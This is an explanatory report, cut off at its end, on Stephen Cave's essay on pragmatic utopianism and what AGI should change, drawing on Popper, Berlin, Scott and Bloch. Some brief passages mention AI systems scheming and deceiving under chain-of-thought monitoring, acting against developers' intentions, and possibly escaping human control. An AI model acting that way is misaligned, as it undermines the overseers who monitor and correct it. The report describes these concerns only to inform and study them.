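# "Principles for a New Utopianism": Stephen Cave's essay on choosing what AGI should change

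## What is the essay, who wrote it and where did it appear?

*Principles for a New Utopianism* is an essay by Stephen Cave, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, about what people should want from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Cave argues that if AGI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want, and that they would still have to make that choice even if they averted catastrophe. He proposes a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope that draws lessons from the turmoil of the twentieth century. The essay appeared in September 2026 as one of the first publications of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for writing about AGI started by researchers at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

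The essay opens with a part called "Trouble in paradise", then sets out its principles and closes with "Building a utopian agenda". According to its short description, it aims to explore how AGI can help establish "the conditions for human flourishing". Philosophers use "flourishing" to mean a life that goes well as a whole, which takes more than survival, comfort or wealth. Establishing the conditions for flourishing is a more modest job than designing it. A government, for example, can provide schools, clinics and free time without deciding what a good life would be for each person who uses them.

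### AGI, utopia and utopianism

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's directors define it as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In April 2025, Google had used a looser definition, AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks (Google, 2025). A system that outdid people at most office work but could not pick up an unfamiliar skill the way a child does might meet Google's definition but would not meet the institute's.

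By the stricter test, AGI has not arrived. Shane Legg, one of the directors, told the Financial Times in September that it was premature to say it had. The directors' launch essay said that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but added, in a line Constantin quoted, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon." Cave's question doesn't depend on whether they are right. Software that falls short of the definition in a few respects could still change how most people work and learn, and if a society waits to choose until everyone agrees that AGI is here, many of the choices may already have been made.

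The English lawyer and statesman Thomas More coined "utopia" in 1516 as the name of an imaginary island, from the Greek for "not" and "place", with a pun on "good place". The word now covers any imagined society much better than those that exist, described so that people can judge or pursue it. Utopianism is the practice of imagining such societies and using them to guide action. People can practise it without thinking that a perfect society is possible, or even that anyone could describe one. Cave's title refers to principles for a utopianism, so a reader should expect advice on how to imagine better societies more than a description of one.

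In everyday English "utopian" is also a put-down, close to "unrealistic", so "pragmatic utopianism" can sound like a contradiction. Cave is not the only writer in 2026 trying to rescue the word. In *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, McManus (2026) reviewed *Utopia for Our Century: A Manifesto of Hope*, a history and defence of utopian thought by David Albertson and Jason Blakely. McManus finds the best of the tradition in "hope without guarantees", a position between blind optimism and the resignation that passes for realism. This is close to Cave's pairing of hope with humility, though McManus reaches it through an argument among socialists and Cave through a question about technology.

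### Stephen Cave

Cave took a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge and then left academia for the British Foreign Office. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Stephen Cave* profile records nearly a decade there as a policy adviser and diplomat, and *Dr Stephen Cave*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), adds that his work included international treaty negotiations. He then returned to writing and research, and now holds a Cambridge grade equivalent to a full professorship. Treaty negotiators look for wording that parties with different aims can all accept, and Cave may well see the choice of a future as a similar problem.

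Cave is Co-Director of the University of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and Academic Director of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the institute's *Stephen Cave* page. (Some older profiles call him the director of both.) The Leverhulme Centre, which dates from 2016, studies the opportunities and risks of AI across several disciplines. The university later created the institute by combining the Leverhulme Centre with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival.

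Cave seems to take the danger of apocalypse seriously, even though he complains that people talk about it too much. He helps to run an institute where colleagues study that danger full time, and the essay's description calls averting apocalypse "not enough" rather than unnecessary.

His research has two strands, both leading towards the essay. One concerns death and the wish to escape it. *Immortality* (2012) was a New Scientist book of the year, and *Should You Choose to Live Forever?*, written with the philosopher John Martin Fischer, followed in 2023. A much longer life is one of the oldest features of imagined utopias, and whether it would be good for the people who got it is a small version of the question Cave now asks about AGI.

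The other strand concerns the ethics of AI, especially the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Cave co-edited *AI Narratives* (2020), a history that starts with the self-moving devices in Homer, and then *Imagining AI* and *Feminist AI* (both 2023). The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describing a research project also called AI Narratives, justifies this work on the grounds that how people talk about a new technology can significantly influence its development, its regulation and its standing with the public. If that is true, a culture with many vivid stories of machines destroying humanity and few of machines helping it to live well has a practical problem as well as a literary one. The premise is plausible but hard to test, because fearful stories and fearful policies may have a common cause, such as an actual danger.

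A sister project, Global AI Narratives, starts from the observation that different cultures see AI very differently. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave examined the predominance of white figures among real and imagined intelligent machines, from humanoid robots and chatbots to stock images and films. Given this work, Cave knows that a picture of the future can leave people out even if nobody decided to exclude them.

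Looking back at the twentieth century is also a habit of Cave's. Some years before the essay, the University of Cambridge announced in *The age of AI* that he would give a talk comparing the rise of AI with the great technological changes of the past and the disruption they caused, "from peasant revolts to world wars". He also planned to explain why some myths about AI are as dangerous as the technology.

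### The DeepMind Institute

The DeepMind Institute publishes essays. Its three directors are all from Google. Shane Legg, who is also managing editor, is a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, chairs the laboratory and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. James Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society.

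The directors wrote that they created the institute because "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate" are necessary for reaching a consensus on the challenges and opportunities facing society. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) added that the institute also aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public. Contributors come from Google DeepMind, the rest of Google and the wider research community, and the directors warned that they "will not always agree".

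On launch day the DeepMind Institute carried Cave's essay and four other pieces:

- *Introducing the DeepMind Institute*, by Legg, Manyika and Hassabis, on why the approach of AGI urgently calls for thinking across disciplines.
- *The case for reasoning transparency*, by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, on keeping an AI system's written "chain of thought" open to people who monitor it for scheming and deception.
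- *Economic policy for AGI*, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, an evaluation of eleven policies for managing the economic disruption that AI may cause.
- *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age*, by Hassabis, a proposal for testing what the most advanced models can do. He had first posted it on X.

Shah and Dragan write about managing deception, Jacobs and Imas about managing economic disruption, and Hassabis, in his framework, about managing the release of powerful models. Cave was the only author in the group to write about the purpose of managing these things. Curi's list of the opening topics includes "human flourishing" alongside economic policy and reasoning transparency.

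More essays followed, including *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* on 24 September (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026). It suggested that AGI may arrive through societies of AI agents whose joint capacities exceed those of any one model, and that people will have to learn to govern such networks and live within them. This does not fit easily with the directors' description of a system that matches the human brain, although Manyika put his name to both. The two views are compatible if a whole society of agents counts as a single system. But they raise different problems for someone choosing a future, because a network of agents and people is already much more like a society, with its own distribution of power.

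According to the disclaimer on everything the institute publishes, its pieces are conversation starters that reflect their authors' ideas and research, and they "should not be read as Google's official view". So it would be a mistake to report Cave's utopianism as Google's plan. But Google executives direct and edit the platform, so readers have reason to ask about the company's interest in a hopeful essay on AGI.

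### September 2026

Cave's essay probably first became available to readers on 16 September 2026, the Wednesday the institute opened to the public. Press reports of the launch appeared that afternoon. The essay's web page metadata gives 4 September as the publication date and 16 September as the date of the last change, most likely because staff set up the page twelve days early and finished it on launch day. The same two timestamps are only thirteen minutes apart for *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, which came out once the site was running. The earlier date for Cave's essay suggests that at least a draft existed by then.

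The news in those weeks was mostly about danger. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for September 2026 (AISN #81), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the risk surged. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry must slow down. Amodei wanted slower releases of the most advanced models, not an outright pause. Legg, giving interviews for the institute's launch four days later, called the idea "worth considering". By 25 September Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, could cite a recent wave of incidents in which AI systems had acted against their developers' intentions, and reports from both OpenAI and Anthropic that they had slowed part of their training to improve safety. Cotra also stressed that researchers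 have no settled method for finding out whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control.

If a draft of the essay was ready on 4 September, Cave wrote it before Amodei spoke, and it is better read as a response to the long-running habit of talking about AI in terms of doom than to that month's headlines. But readers saw it alongside those headlines. The line "Averting apocalypse is not enough: we need visions of utopia too" could seem badly timed, since companies were still struggling to avert apocalypse, or overdue, since a slowdown gives people time and someone has to say what they should use it for.

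Ball objected to the talk of doom on different grounds. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed, and urged people to challenge it. Cave concedes much more to the pessimists. He accepts that apocalypse is something to avert, but says averting it is "not enough" and asks what people would want afterwards.

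## Why did utopian thinking come to be distrusted?

Utopian thinking came to be distrusted after several twentieth-century governments killed enormous numbers of people while carrying out ambitious plans for a better society. Cave wants a new utopianism that learns from that history. If imagining a better society was itself the mistake, the lesson would be to stop, so he needs the fault to lie in something narrower that a later utopianism could leave out.

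Critics of utopian thinking usually cite communist regimes. Stalin forced Soviet peasants onto collective farms from 1929, and millions starved in the famine of the early 1930s. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, merging Chinese farms into vast communes to catch up with the industrial powers, and tens of millions died of hunger. The Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities in 1975 to build an agrarian society, and in less than four years roughly a fifth of the population, perhaps more, had died. Nazi Germany is also an example, if a racial empire counts as a utopia.

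It is less obvious that utopian visions caused the killing. All four regimes were dictatorships, three of them came to power through civil war, and dictators with no interest in utopia have also committed massacres. Anyone who blames utopian thinking therefore has to explain how a hopeful vision leads to a famine or a purge. The philosophers Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin and the political scientist James C. Scott each gave a different explanation.

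A utopia can also go wrong without a state behind it. *The Allure of Eden on Earth* (Crispin, 2026) recalls the Peoples Temple, a Californian cult that moved to Guyana to build an Eden and ended in a mass suicide that left more than 900 people dead. Crispin discusses a 1980 book on the cult by the novelist Shiva Naipaul, who compared it with the revolutionary groups of the same years. Huey Newton, a founder of the Black Panthers, claimed that their programme had taken 20 minutes to compose. Naipaul thought that only the powerless could write "a manifesto in twenty minutes that demanded everything". The complaint against Stalin or Mao is nearly the opposite, because they had more than enough power to pursue such demands.

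Some of the distrust is much older. According to Lewis, in *Where on Earth is Utopia now?*, Thomas More filled the original *Utopia* with contradictions and trusted readers to work through them. The name of the traveller who praises the island means "speaker of nonsense" in Greek. The Utopians eat meat but have slaves kill the animals so that they can keep thinking of themselves as compassionate, and they put rebellious slaves to death "like wild beasts". Karl Marx was also dismissive of utopias, and McManus recounts that he mocked rival socialists for writing recipes for the cookshops of the future.

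### Popper on blueprints

Popper left Vienna for New Zealand in 1937 and wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) there during the war. He was chiefly a philosopher of science, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that people outside universities know him best for his attack on totalitarianism and his defence of an "open society", in which people can question their institutions and must take responsibility for their own lives. Many find that freedom hard to bear. *The Open Society*, a chapter on Popper from UCL Digital Press, describes his charge that some of the greatest Western thinkers, Plato above all, gave in to the temptation to escape it and urged a return to something like the closed, tribal society "under the guise of Utopia".

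Popper (1948), in *Utopia and Violence*, a short piece that began as an address in Brussels, defined utopianism more narrowly than dictionaries do. He meant the belief that rational politics has to start from a blueprint of the ideal state, together with a second blueprint of the historical path to it. His case against it, put together from the book and the address, runs as follows:

1. The utopian reasons that an action is rational only if it serves some end. People who want to act rationally in politics must therefore settle what the ideal society is before they do anything else.
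2. Science cannot settle that. Physics can show someone how to build a plough or an atomic bomb but not whether to build one, and social science is no better at choosing between two ideals. Argument can help, but only with people who are willing to listen.
3. Supporters of rival ideals will therefore disagree somewhat as rival religions do. Since the plan needs one definite aim, the planner must win the others over or crush them.
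4. Building the ideal society takes a long time, and people's wishes change while it goes on. If the aim changed too, the sacrifices made so far might turn out to lead away from it. To hold the aim steady, the planner suppresses criticism and tries to stamp out even the memory of other ideals.
5. Nobody can properly test or correct a plan for a whole society. Popper makes this point in the book. When everything changes at once, it is impossible to tell which change caused which result, and officials who have silenced complaints do not hear about the harm.
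6. Meanwhile the living pay for a goal that may never arrive. The reasoning has no natural stopping place either, since it would sacrifice each future period to the one after it.

The weak point in Popper's argument is the step from "science cannot settle it" to force. People often settle unscientific disagreements peacefully, by voting, bargaining or leaving each other alone, and Popper himself counts compromise among the alternatives to violence. His argument works because a blueprint leaves so little to bargain over. A parliament can compromise on a tax rate, but it can't build half of one ideal society and half of another without giving up both designs. So the argument is strong against a complete plan that everyone must serve for decades, and against the coercion needed to keep such a plan fixed. It is much weaker against someone who describes a better society, argues for it, and reconsiders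 after losing an election.

Popper's criticism left room for ambitious reform. "I do not criticize political ideals as such," he told the Brussels audience, and he noted that people had achieved many ideals which others once declared impossible, such as institutions that keep the peace without tyranny. He saw no reason why an international court and police force should not succeed too, and he wanted a guaranteed minimum income. These are large proposals, and no world police force exists even now, so the size of a reform can't be what separates an acceptable plan from a utopian one.

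Popper's rule was that reformers should get rid of "concrete evils" and not pursue "abstract goods". In *The Open Society* he called this piecemeal social engineering. It differs from utopianism in its method, because reformers change one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the schools, compare the result with what they expected, and adjust. If an insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and a government can repair or scrap it. The later history of the Black Panthers illustrates the contrast. By the late 1970s, according to Crispin, little remained of the movement apart from buses to take families to visit prisoners, a small school and some hours of clinic time. Popper would presumably have approved of all of these, and might have thought the group should have started with them.

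Popper thought evils make better targets than ideal goods because people can agree on them. He argued that anyone can meet the sick or the unemployed and hear what is wrong, whereas we know ideal goods only from dreams and the words of prophets. People do often agree on evils, but less often than he suggests. For centuries, many people who saw slavery every day did not think of it as an evil that should be removed, and opponents had to persuade them that a society could do without it. Persuading people of that requires imagining something better as well as paying attention to suffering.

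How much of this applies to Cave depends on what he means by "conditions for human flourishing". Popper wanted to leave happiness to private effort, but he also wanted to build hospitals and fight illiteracy, which almost anyone would count as creating conditions for living well, so he and Cave may be closer than Cave's title suggests. They disagree about Cave's call for "visions of utopia". Popper accepted that someone might feel indebted to an inspiring vision, but denied that this created any duty to make it real.

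AGI also complicates his point about testing. He assumed that large changes come from planners and that, without a grand plan, society will mostly change in manageable pieces. A technology that altered work, schooling and government within a few years would break this assumption even if nobody had planned the changes. Researchers would have the same trouble working out which change had caused which effect as under a grand plan, and undoing a change would be about as hard. Slowing the change down, or introducing it in one place before another, might restore the conditions for piecemeal reform, but declining to draw up a blueprint would not.

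### Berlin on values that conflict

Popper's planner fails because nobody can prove which ideal is right. Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, thought there was no right ideal to find. He made the argument in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" and gave its most personal version thirty years later in "The Pursuit of the Ideal".

Berlin said that Western thinkers from Plato onwards had mostly shared three assumptions: every real question has one true answer, there is a reliable way to discover it, and all the true answers fit together. If that is right, someone could in principle combine the answers into a description of the perfect life and the perfect society. Berlin denied that the answers fit together. Complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with a decent life for the weak, and a judge who shows an offender mercy gives up some justice. In each case both values are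 real, and the conflict does not come from a misunderstanding. Berlin therefore concluded that a world in which all good things exist together is "conceptually incoherent", not just unrealistic.

Berlin made two claims about values that a toy example can separate. Suppose someone could score every achievable society from 0 to 10 for liberty and again for equality. Berlin's claim that values are incompatible means that no society scores 10 on both. He also held that values often have no common measure, which is why he would have disliked this scoring. If one society scored 8 for liberty and 5 for equality, and another scored 5 and 8, there might be no fact about which is better overall. This second claim rules out a single best society. With a common measure, there could still be a best compromise, and a planner could claim to have calculated it.

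In the same example, a country that scores 4 and 3 can still move to 6 and 6 without giving anything up. Berlin's argument does not show that any existing country has reached the point where every gain requires a loss elsewhere. A world without extreme poverty, where people had long, healthy lives and free time, might be better than the present one in nearly every way, though people would still face hard choices between liberty and equality. Berlin's argument rules out a perfect society and a single best way of living, but it allows for several very good societies that differ from each other.

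Some conflicts of value come from scarcity, and technology can ease those. Parents who must choose between earning money and seeing their children would face an easier choice in a richer world with a shorter working week. Justice and mercy would still conflict however rich the world became. A utopian who expects AGI to bring abundance can fairly claim that abundance would remove some of Berlin's trade-offs, but needs to say which ones.

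Berlin also explained how the belief in perfection leads to killing. If a final solution to humanity's problems is possible, its benefits last for ever, and almost any sacrifice is justified. In terms of expected value, an unlimited benefit outweighs any finite harm, even if the chance of success is small. Leaders who think this way will sacrifice as many people as it takes. Berlin observed that the sacrifices certainly happen, but the perfect society does not appear. Popper had already rejected this reasoning on moral grounds. He said the argument for sacrificing one generation to later ones gets no better with more promised happiness or with more generations to enjoy it. Berlin instead denies that the infinite benefit is possible, which leaves people free to accept ordinary sacrifices for finite improvements.

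Berlin thought that nothing did more than utopias to widen people's sense of what human beings could become, but that utopias used as guides to conduct could prove "literally fatal". That is awkward for Cave, since a "utopian agenda" is presumably meant to guide what people do. But his warning fits perfect societies much better than it fits imperfect ones that are far better than today's. Berlin's own advice was to keep looking for a tolerable balance between competing values, and to expect to adjust it.

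### Scott and the Tanzanian villages

James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale, studied plans that failed to achieve their own aims, including some that were well meant. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) opens with an example from forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because officials could easily count the trees and predict the revenue. The first crop grew very well because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. After two or three generations of spruce, production had fallen by 20 to 30 per cent, according to an estimate that Scott cites. The plan had ignored everything in the forest that did not appear in the accounts, and the damage took about a century to become clear.

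Scott's main African case is the resettlement of rural Tanzania between 1973 and 1976. President Julius Nyerere wanted to bring scattered farming families together in villages, where the government could give them schools, clinics and clean water and they would farm partly in common. He called the policy *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood". In the late 1960s he insisted that people should join the villages by choice. Few did, and at the end of 1973 he required the whole rural population to live in villages by the end of 1976.

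At least five million people moved. Officials chose many of the sites because they were close to a main road, laid out the houses in lines and set rules about what to plant. In some districts they burned or pulled down the old houses so that nobody could go back. The farmers had known which ground held water in a dry year, when to let a field rest and where to graze cattle, and much of this knowledge was useless in a new place. About 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land that could not support permanent cultivation, so people had to walk long distances to fields that could. Tanzania had to import large quantities of food from 1973 to 1975. Nyerere said that the 1.2 billion shillings this food cost would have bought a cow for every family in the country.

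Drought also hit Tanzania in those years, so the resettlement can't be blamed for all the imports. But the villages were plainly put in the wrong places, as almost any local farmer could have pointed out. Scott chose the case partly because Nyerere meant the campaign as a welfare project, not as a way to punish an ethnic group or seize anyone's harvest.

Scott thought that the worst disasters happen only when four things combine: a state that simplifies society so that officials can measure it; great confidence that experts can redesign life scientifically, which he called "high modernism"; a government willing to use force; and a population too weak to resist. Tanzania had the first three to some degree, but its government was not very strong, and many farmers stalled or gradually left the villages. Scott suggested that this was one reason the outcome was much milder than in Stalin's Soviet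 Union.

This account distinguishes a plan's ambition from its danger more clearly than Popper's does. It is an argument against designs drawn up far away that override what local people know, especially when those people cannot refuse, but not against governments as such. Scott accepted that the same official measurement makes public health work possible, and thought large companies could impose uniformity on local life as thoroughly as states. He advised planners to take small steps, prefer reversible ones, expect surprises and leave room for the inventiveness of the people affected.

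His evidence is limited because he set out to explain failures, as the book's subtitle indicates, and a collection of failures can't show how often large plans fail. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox was a worldwide scheme run by experts, and the disease was gone by the end of the 1970s. But the campaign had a narrow target, the kind of concrete evil that Popper recommended attacking.

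An AGI with good data on soil and rainfall would presumably not put a village on barren ground. But the farmers lacked the power to say no as well as the chance to explain, and giving planners better information doesn't give farmers that power. It could make the farmers' position worse, because a planner who is usually right has a better excuse for not listening.

### Bloch and the cost of having no picture

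These critics said little about what happens to a society that stops imagining a better one. Ernst Bloch, a German Marxist philosopher, took up that question in the three volumes of *The Principle of Hope*, which he drafted in exile in the United States between 1938 and 1947 and published in East Germany in the 1950s. He collects signs of longing for a better life from daydreams, fairy tales, music, architecture and even shop windows. He treats them as evidence that people can be dimly aware of something that does not exist yet but could, and that they discover it through hope. Someone who has never imagined a different society is likely to assume the present one is inevitable.

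Bloch distinguished "abstract" utopias, which only console people or help them escape, from the "concrete" ones he valued, which connect with tendencies already at work in the world. A beggar's dream of waking up as a king is abstract. Weavers' vision of a ten-hour day is closer to concrete if machines are already raising output and workers are starting to organise. The distinction is appealing but hard to apply, because revolutionaries usually believe that existing tendencies favour their cause.

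In *Heritage of Our Times* (1935), Bloch also argued that the German left had offered people economic analysis and left their longings for home, meaning and renewal to the Nazis, who knew how to use them. This can't be the whole explanation for Hitler's rise, since many other things contributed, including mass unemployment. But it still has some force as a warning that people will go on wanting a vision of a better future even if decent people stop offering one.

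*Utopia for Our Century*, the book by Albertson and Blakely that McManus reviewed, draws a related argument from More's *Utopia*. In More's dialogue, a lawyer defends brutal punishment as the only realistic way to keep order. The traveller answers that Utopia is safer with milder penalties, largely because it has few poor people, and that England makes people into thieves and then punishes them for it. On this reading, a utopia shows readers how far their society falls short of principles they already claim to hold. Albertson and Blakely add that much of what passed for common sense in More's London, such as hanging thieves and the divine right of kings, has since vanished. This shows that "realists" can be badly wrong about what is possible. It doesn't show that More's book contributed to the change, and many other things that sounded impossible in 1516 still are.

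The Soviet case doesn't fully support either side. Marx had refused to draw up detailed plans, so when the Bolsheviks took power in 1917 they found almost nothing in his work about how to run a socialist economy, as Popper himself pointed out in *The Open Society*. They were certain of their ultimate goal but had no design that anyone could have checked for faults beforehand. A fuller picture, open to criticism, might have exposed some of the problems before millions of people had to live with them.

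Bloch's own life is a strong argument against relying on hope alone. He publicly defended Stalin's show trials of 1936 to 1938, in which old revolutionaries confessed to invented crimes and were executed. He later fell out with the East German authorities, who forced him to retire in 1957, and he stayed in the West when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. In his first lecture at Tübingen that year, he asked whether hope can be disappointed. He answered that it can and must be, because a hope that nothing could disappoint would be certainty. A utopian who took this seriously would have to say in advance what would count as a disappointment and ensure that people were free to report it. Popper asked much the same of people making limited reforms, such as changes to an insurance scheme.

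## What does the essay propose?

Cave proposes that people choose what AGI should change, with both humility and hope. This outline comes from the summary published with the essay, which doesn't list the principles or the items on the agenda. It still shows some of what the proposal must assume and where humility and hope are likely to conflict.

### Why people would have to choose

Cave argues for choosing what AGI should change, starting from the condition "If AGI is to transform society". Even a transformation that matters to people wouldn't be enough to support his conclusion. AGI must also be able to change society in more than one way, people's decisions must be able to affect which way it goes, and deciding must work better than letting the changes happen.

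The claim that deciding in advance works better is open to dispute. People took up the telephone without first agreeing what it should do to family life or business, and few of them regretted it. A supporter of Cave could answer that they had decades to notice problems and adjust, and that AGI may not allow so much time. That is a good reason to think ahead, but it also makes doing so harder, because people would have to choose before seeing much of what the technology does.

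People can affect the outcome only if engineers can make an AGI do what its operators intend and societies can influence what the operators use it for. In their launch essay, the institute's directors name "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a concern, alongside cybersecurity and biological risks, as Constantin reported. Even if engineers kept control of the systems, societies could fail to influence their use. Ten companies with perfectly obedient systems might each replace most of their staff because the other nine were doing so, and produce a level of unemployment that none of them wanted.

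Some safety measures already settle part of what comes afterwards. This is a reason to think about safety and visions of utopia together, rather than leaving utopia until later, as a critic might propose, because a society that fails to avert catastrophe will have no use for such visions. It doesn't show how much effort should go to each. If a government allowed only three companies to run the most capable models, it might reduce the risk of misuse, but it would also give those companies a great deal of power over the economy. Officials weighing such a rule would need some idea of the society they were trying to protect.

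### Humility and hope

The summary doesn't define humility, which could mean being unsure whether a goal is good or being unsure whether a policy will achieve it. For example, someone might be confident that a three-day working week would make most lives better but have no idea whether AGI will bring one about.

More evidence mostly helps with the second kind of doubt. In a passage Curi quoted, the institute's directors wrote that contributors "will likely change their minds, as more data and information comes to light". Data from a trial of the three-day week could show what happened to people's incomes, health and friendships, but not how much income a free afternoon is worth. A utopian who was humble only about predictions would keep revising the policy without ever reconsidering the goal, which is roughly what Popper feared.

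Hope doesn't require certainty, as Bloch pointed out, and it doesn't require good odds either. A patient who knows the odds are poor can still hope to recover, as long as recovery is possible. So a hopeful utopianism has to hold that a much better society is possible and that people's efforts could make it more likely, but it doesn't have to predict that AGI will turn out well.

The two attitudes conflict most clearly over commitment. Suppose a government plans to use the wealth from AGI to pay everyone an income for life. A humble government would start with a trial that it could cancel if it went badly. But a 20-year-old deciding whether to spend six years training for a profession needs to know whether the income will still be there at 40. If the government can cancel the income at any time, a cautious person will plan as though it didn't exist, and the government will learn little from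 the trial about how people would live if they could rely on it. A binding promise would let people build their lives around the income, but it would also make mistakes much harder to correct.

A partial solution is to promise a minimum and experiment with anything beyond it. The government could guarantee a modest income permanently and vary any payments above that, or give ten years' notice of any cut. Someone would still have to decide how much to promise before seeing the evidence, and a person guided by humility will often choose a different amount from one guided by hope.

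### The conditions for flourishing

According to the essay's description, AGI "can help" establish the conditions for flourishing. AGI could still make things worse if people use it badly, and the word "help" suggests that people would have to do some of the work. AGI could plausibly speed up medical research or provide cheap, patient tutoring. It could also advise on a law protecting free speech, but the law would do little unless courts and officials respected it.

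AGI could also supply one condition while weakening another. Employees have some power over their employers because they can stop working. If machines could do their jobs, employees might have better healthcare and more leisure than before but much less ability to object to how they were treated. Whether they were flourishing would depend on how much that loss mattered, and could not be judged from the goods they received alone.

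Planners can take options away even when they don't prescribe a particular way of life. A town that offers every child an excellent AI tutor gives families more choices. But if it closes the ordinary schools to pay for the tutors, parents who want their children to learn in a classroom with other children lose that option.

No set of conditions is perfectly neutral. A society organised around abundant leisure suits people who want to paint or look after their grandchildren better than people who take pride in being needed at work. It could still be far more tolerant than a society with an official ideal of the good life, but its planners would have to admit which lives they were making harder. The phrase "visions of utopia" in the description is plural, which may mean that Cave wants several pictures of a good society to compete. That would fit an emphasis on conditions, but the plural is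 weak evidence because the description is only one line long and an editor may have written it.

The title of the third part, "Building a utopian agenda", suggests action. An agenda can be much looser than a blueprint. It might list problems to work on and leave the solutions open, and people can drop or reorder items without abandoning the whole. But it must be specific enough to be useful. "Use AGI to improve health" would exclude almost nothing. A government could act on a proposal like "spend the first gains on diseases that mainly affect poor countries", and critics could dispute it.

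## Can a utopianism be pragmatic and still be utopian?

The more cautious and specific Cave's agenda becomes, the more it looks like ordinary policy. A health minister with no interest in utopia could also propose spending the first gains from AGI on the diseases of poor countries, so critics can dismiss the agenda as reform under a grander title. If it becomes more ambitious, it starts to resemble the projects that gave utopia a bad name. Other critics can object that any utopian goal, however modest, brings back the dangers of those projects.

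An example invented for this report makes the answers easier to compare. Suppose AGI systems in one country can do most paid work for less than it costs to employ a person. Output doesn't fall, so the country could feed and house everyone as well as before. But most households lived on wages, and much of that money now goes to whoever owns the systems. Three officials have to respond. The first has a complete design for a society without jobs, the second wants to repair particular harms as they appear, and the third is a pragmatic utopian, who has a picture of a much better society but expects parts of it to be wrong.

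### Webb on the tame utopia

Darren Webb, an education researcher at the University of Sheffield, made the first complaint to a conference of fellow scholars of utopia. In *The Domestication of Utopia and the Climate Crisis* (2020), he observes that utopia is respectable again and that newspapers now run series on utopian thinking. He thinks utopia, "a once dangerous creature," has become "a domesticated pet," respectable because it lost what had made it threatening.

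Webb dates the change in utopia's meaning to 1989. As communist governments fell, critics insisted that utopia leads to totalitarianism, and hardly anyone on the left disputed it. Utopia had meant a different social system that could inspire people to fight for it, but its defenders redefined it as something partial and provisional, such as an open-ended process or a thought experiment. Scholars could then call almost any decent proposal utopian. Webb says much of the result can't be distinguished from Popper's piecemeal engineering. He accepts that these gentler readings of utopia are not wrong, but objects that "structures of power have nothing to fear from them."

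In the example, the second official might pay displaced workers a monthly income and open some evening classes. If the government called this programme utopian, Webb would presumably point out that the same people still owned the AGI systems, and that the label made it harder to notice that nobody had proposed anything else.

Cave is an obvious target for Webb's criticism. Cave's terms "pragmatic" and "humility" are close to the adjectives Webb complains about, and his wish to learn from the twentieth century could be the same concession Webb thinks the left made too easily.

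But Webb offers little evidence that untamed utopias achieve more. His main example of a movement without an analysis of the whole system is Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, and he fully credits it with raising public attention to the climate crisis to record levels. His own alternative combines practical projects such as mutual aid, a programme that treats society as a single system, and communism. He writes, "We tear the world apart to create the world anew," describing the kind of all-at-once change that Popper warned against.

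Webb does have a safeguard in mind. Borrowing from the critics Fredric Jameson and David Harvey, he distinguishes a utopian programme, which brings utopia into politics, from a vaguer utopian impulse, which stops any one programme from becoming dogma. This could work if people remained free to act on the impulse after the programme's supporters had won power, but he doesn't describe an institution that would protect them. His complaint still leaves Cave with something to answer, because the word "utopian" adds nothing if the agenda only asks for what a sensible minister would have done anyway.

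### Can a modest goal be dangerous?

Utopianism also still has opponents. *Carlos Martínez Gorriarán* (Cervantes Garrido, 2026) is an interview with the former Spanish member of parliament, who had just published *Utopía y desastre*, a history of utopian thought. Gorriarán called utopian thinking "a kind of emotional blackmail".

That could happen in the example, where a union wants to keep human bus drivers. If the government only wants a cheaper bus service, its dispute with the union is about money. But if the aim is to free humanity from labour, the union is standing in the way of a better world, and officials have a reason to stop listening to it. This danger depends less on the size of the goal than on whether people use the goal to win arguments about the means. A modest utopia could produce it, and so could a government with no utopia that appealed to national survival instead.

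Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, prefers to drop utopia altogether. *Protopia* (Kelly, 2026) takes its title from the word he coined in 2011 for his alternative, a plausible and desirable future that arrives through small improvements. He thinks utopia is impossible because new problems drive progress, and undesirable because it would be boring and would optimise for one set of values when people keep changing their minds about what matters. "One person's utopia will become another person's prison," he writes. He also rejects treating utopia as an ideal rather than a destination, because that still ignores the trade-offs in every benefit.

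Much of this depends on defining utopia as a world with no problems, or far fewer. A pragmatic utopian can agree that a country without poverty would have new troubles, and still want one. Small steps also carry a risk. If firms in the example replaced 4 per cent of their remaining human jobs each year, no single year would seem dramatic, and each might bring cheaper goods. After thirty years, about 70 per cent of the jobs would be gone. People who judged each step separately could arrive at a society that none of them would have chosen, and protopia gives them no obvious way to foresee this unless they also look at where the steps lead.

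A middle position therefore has to keep a long-term view without letting it be used against people who object. Nozick, Wright and Levitas each tried to do this with a different safeguard.

### Nozick's framework

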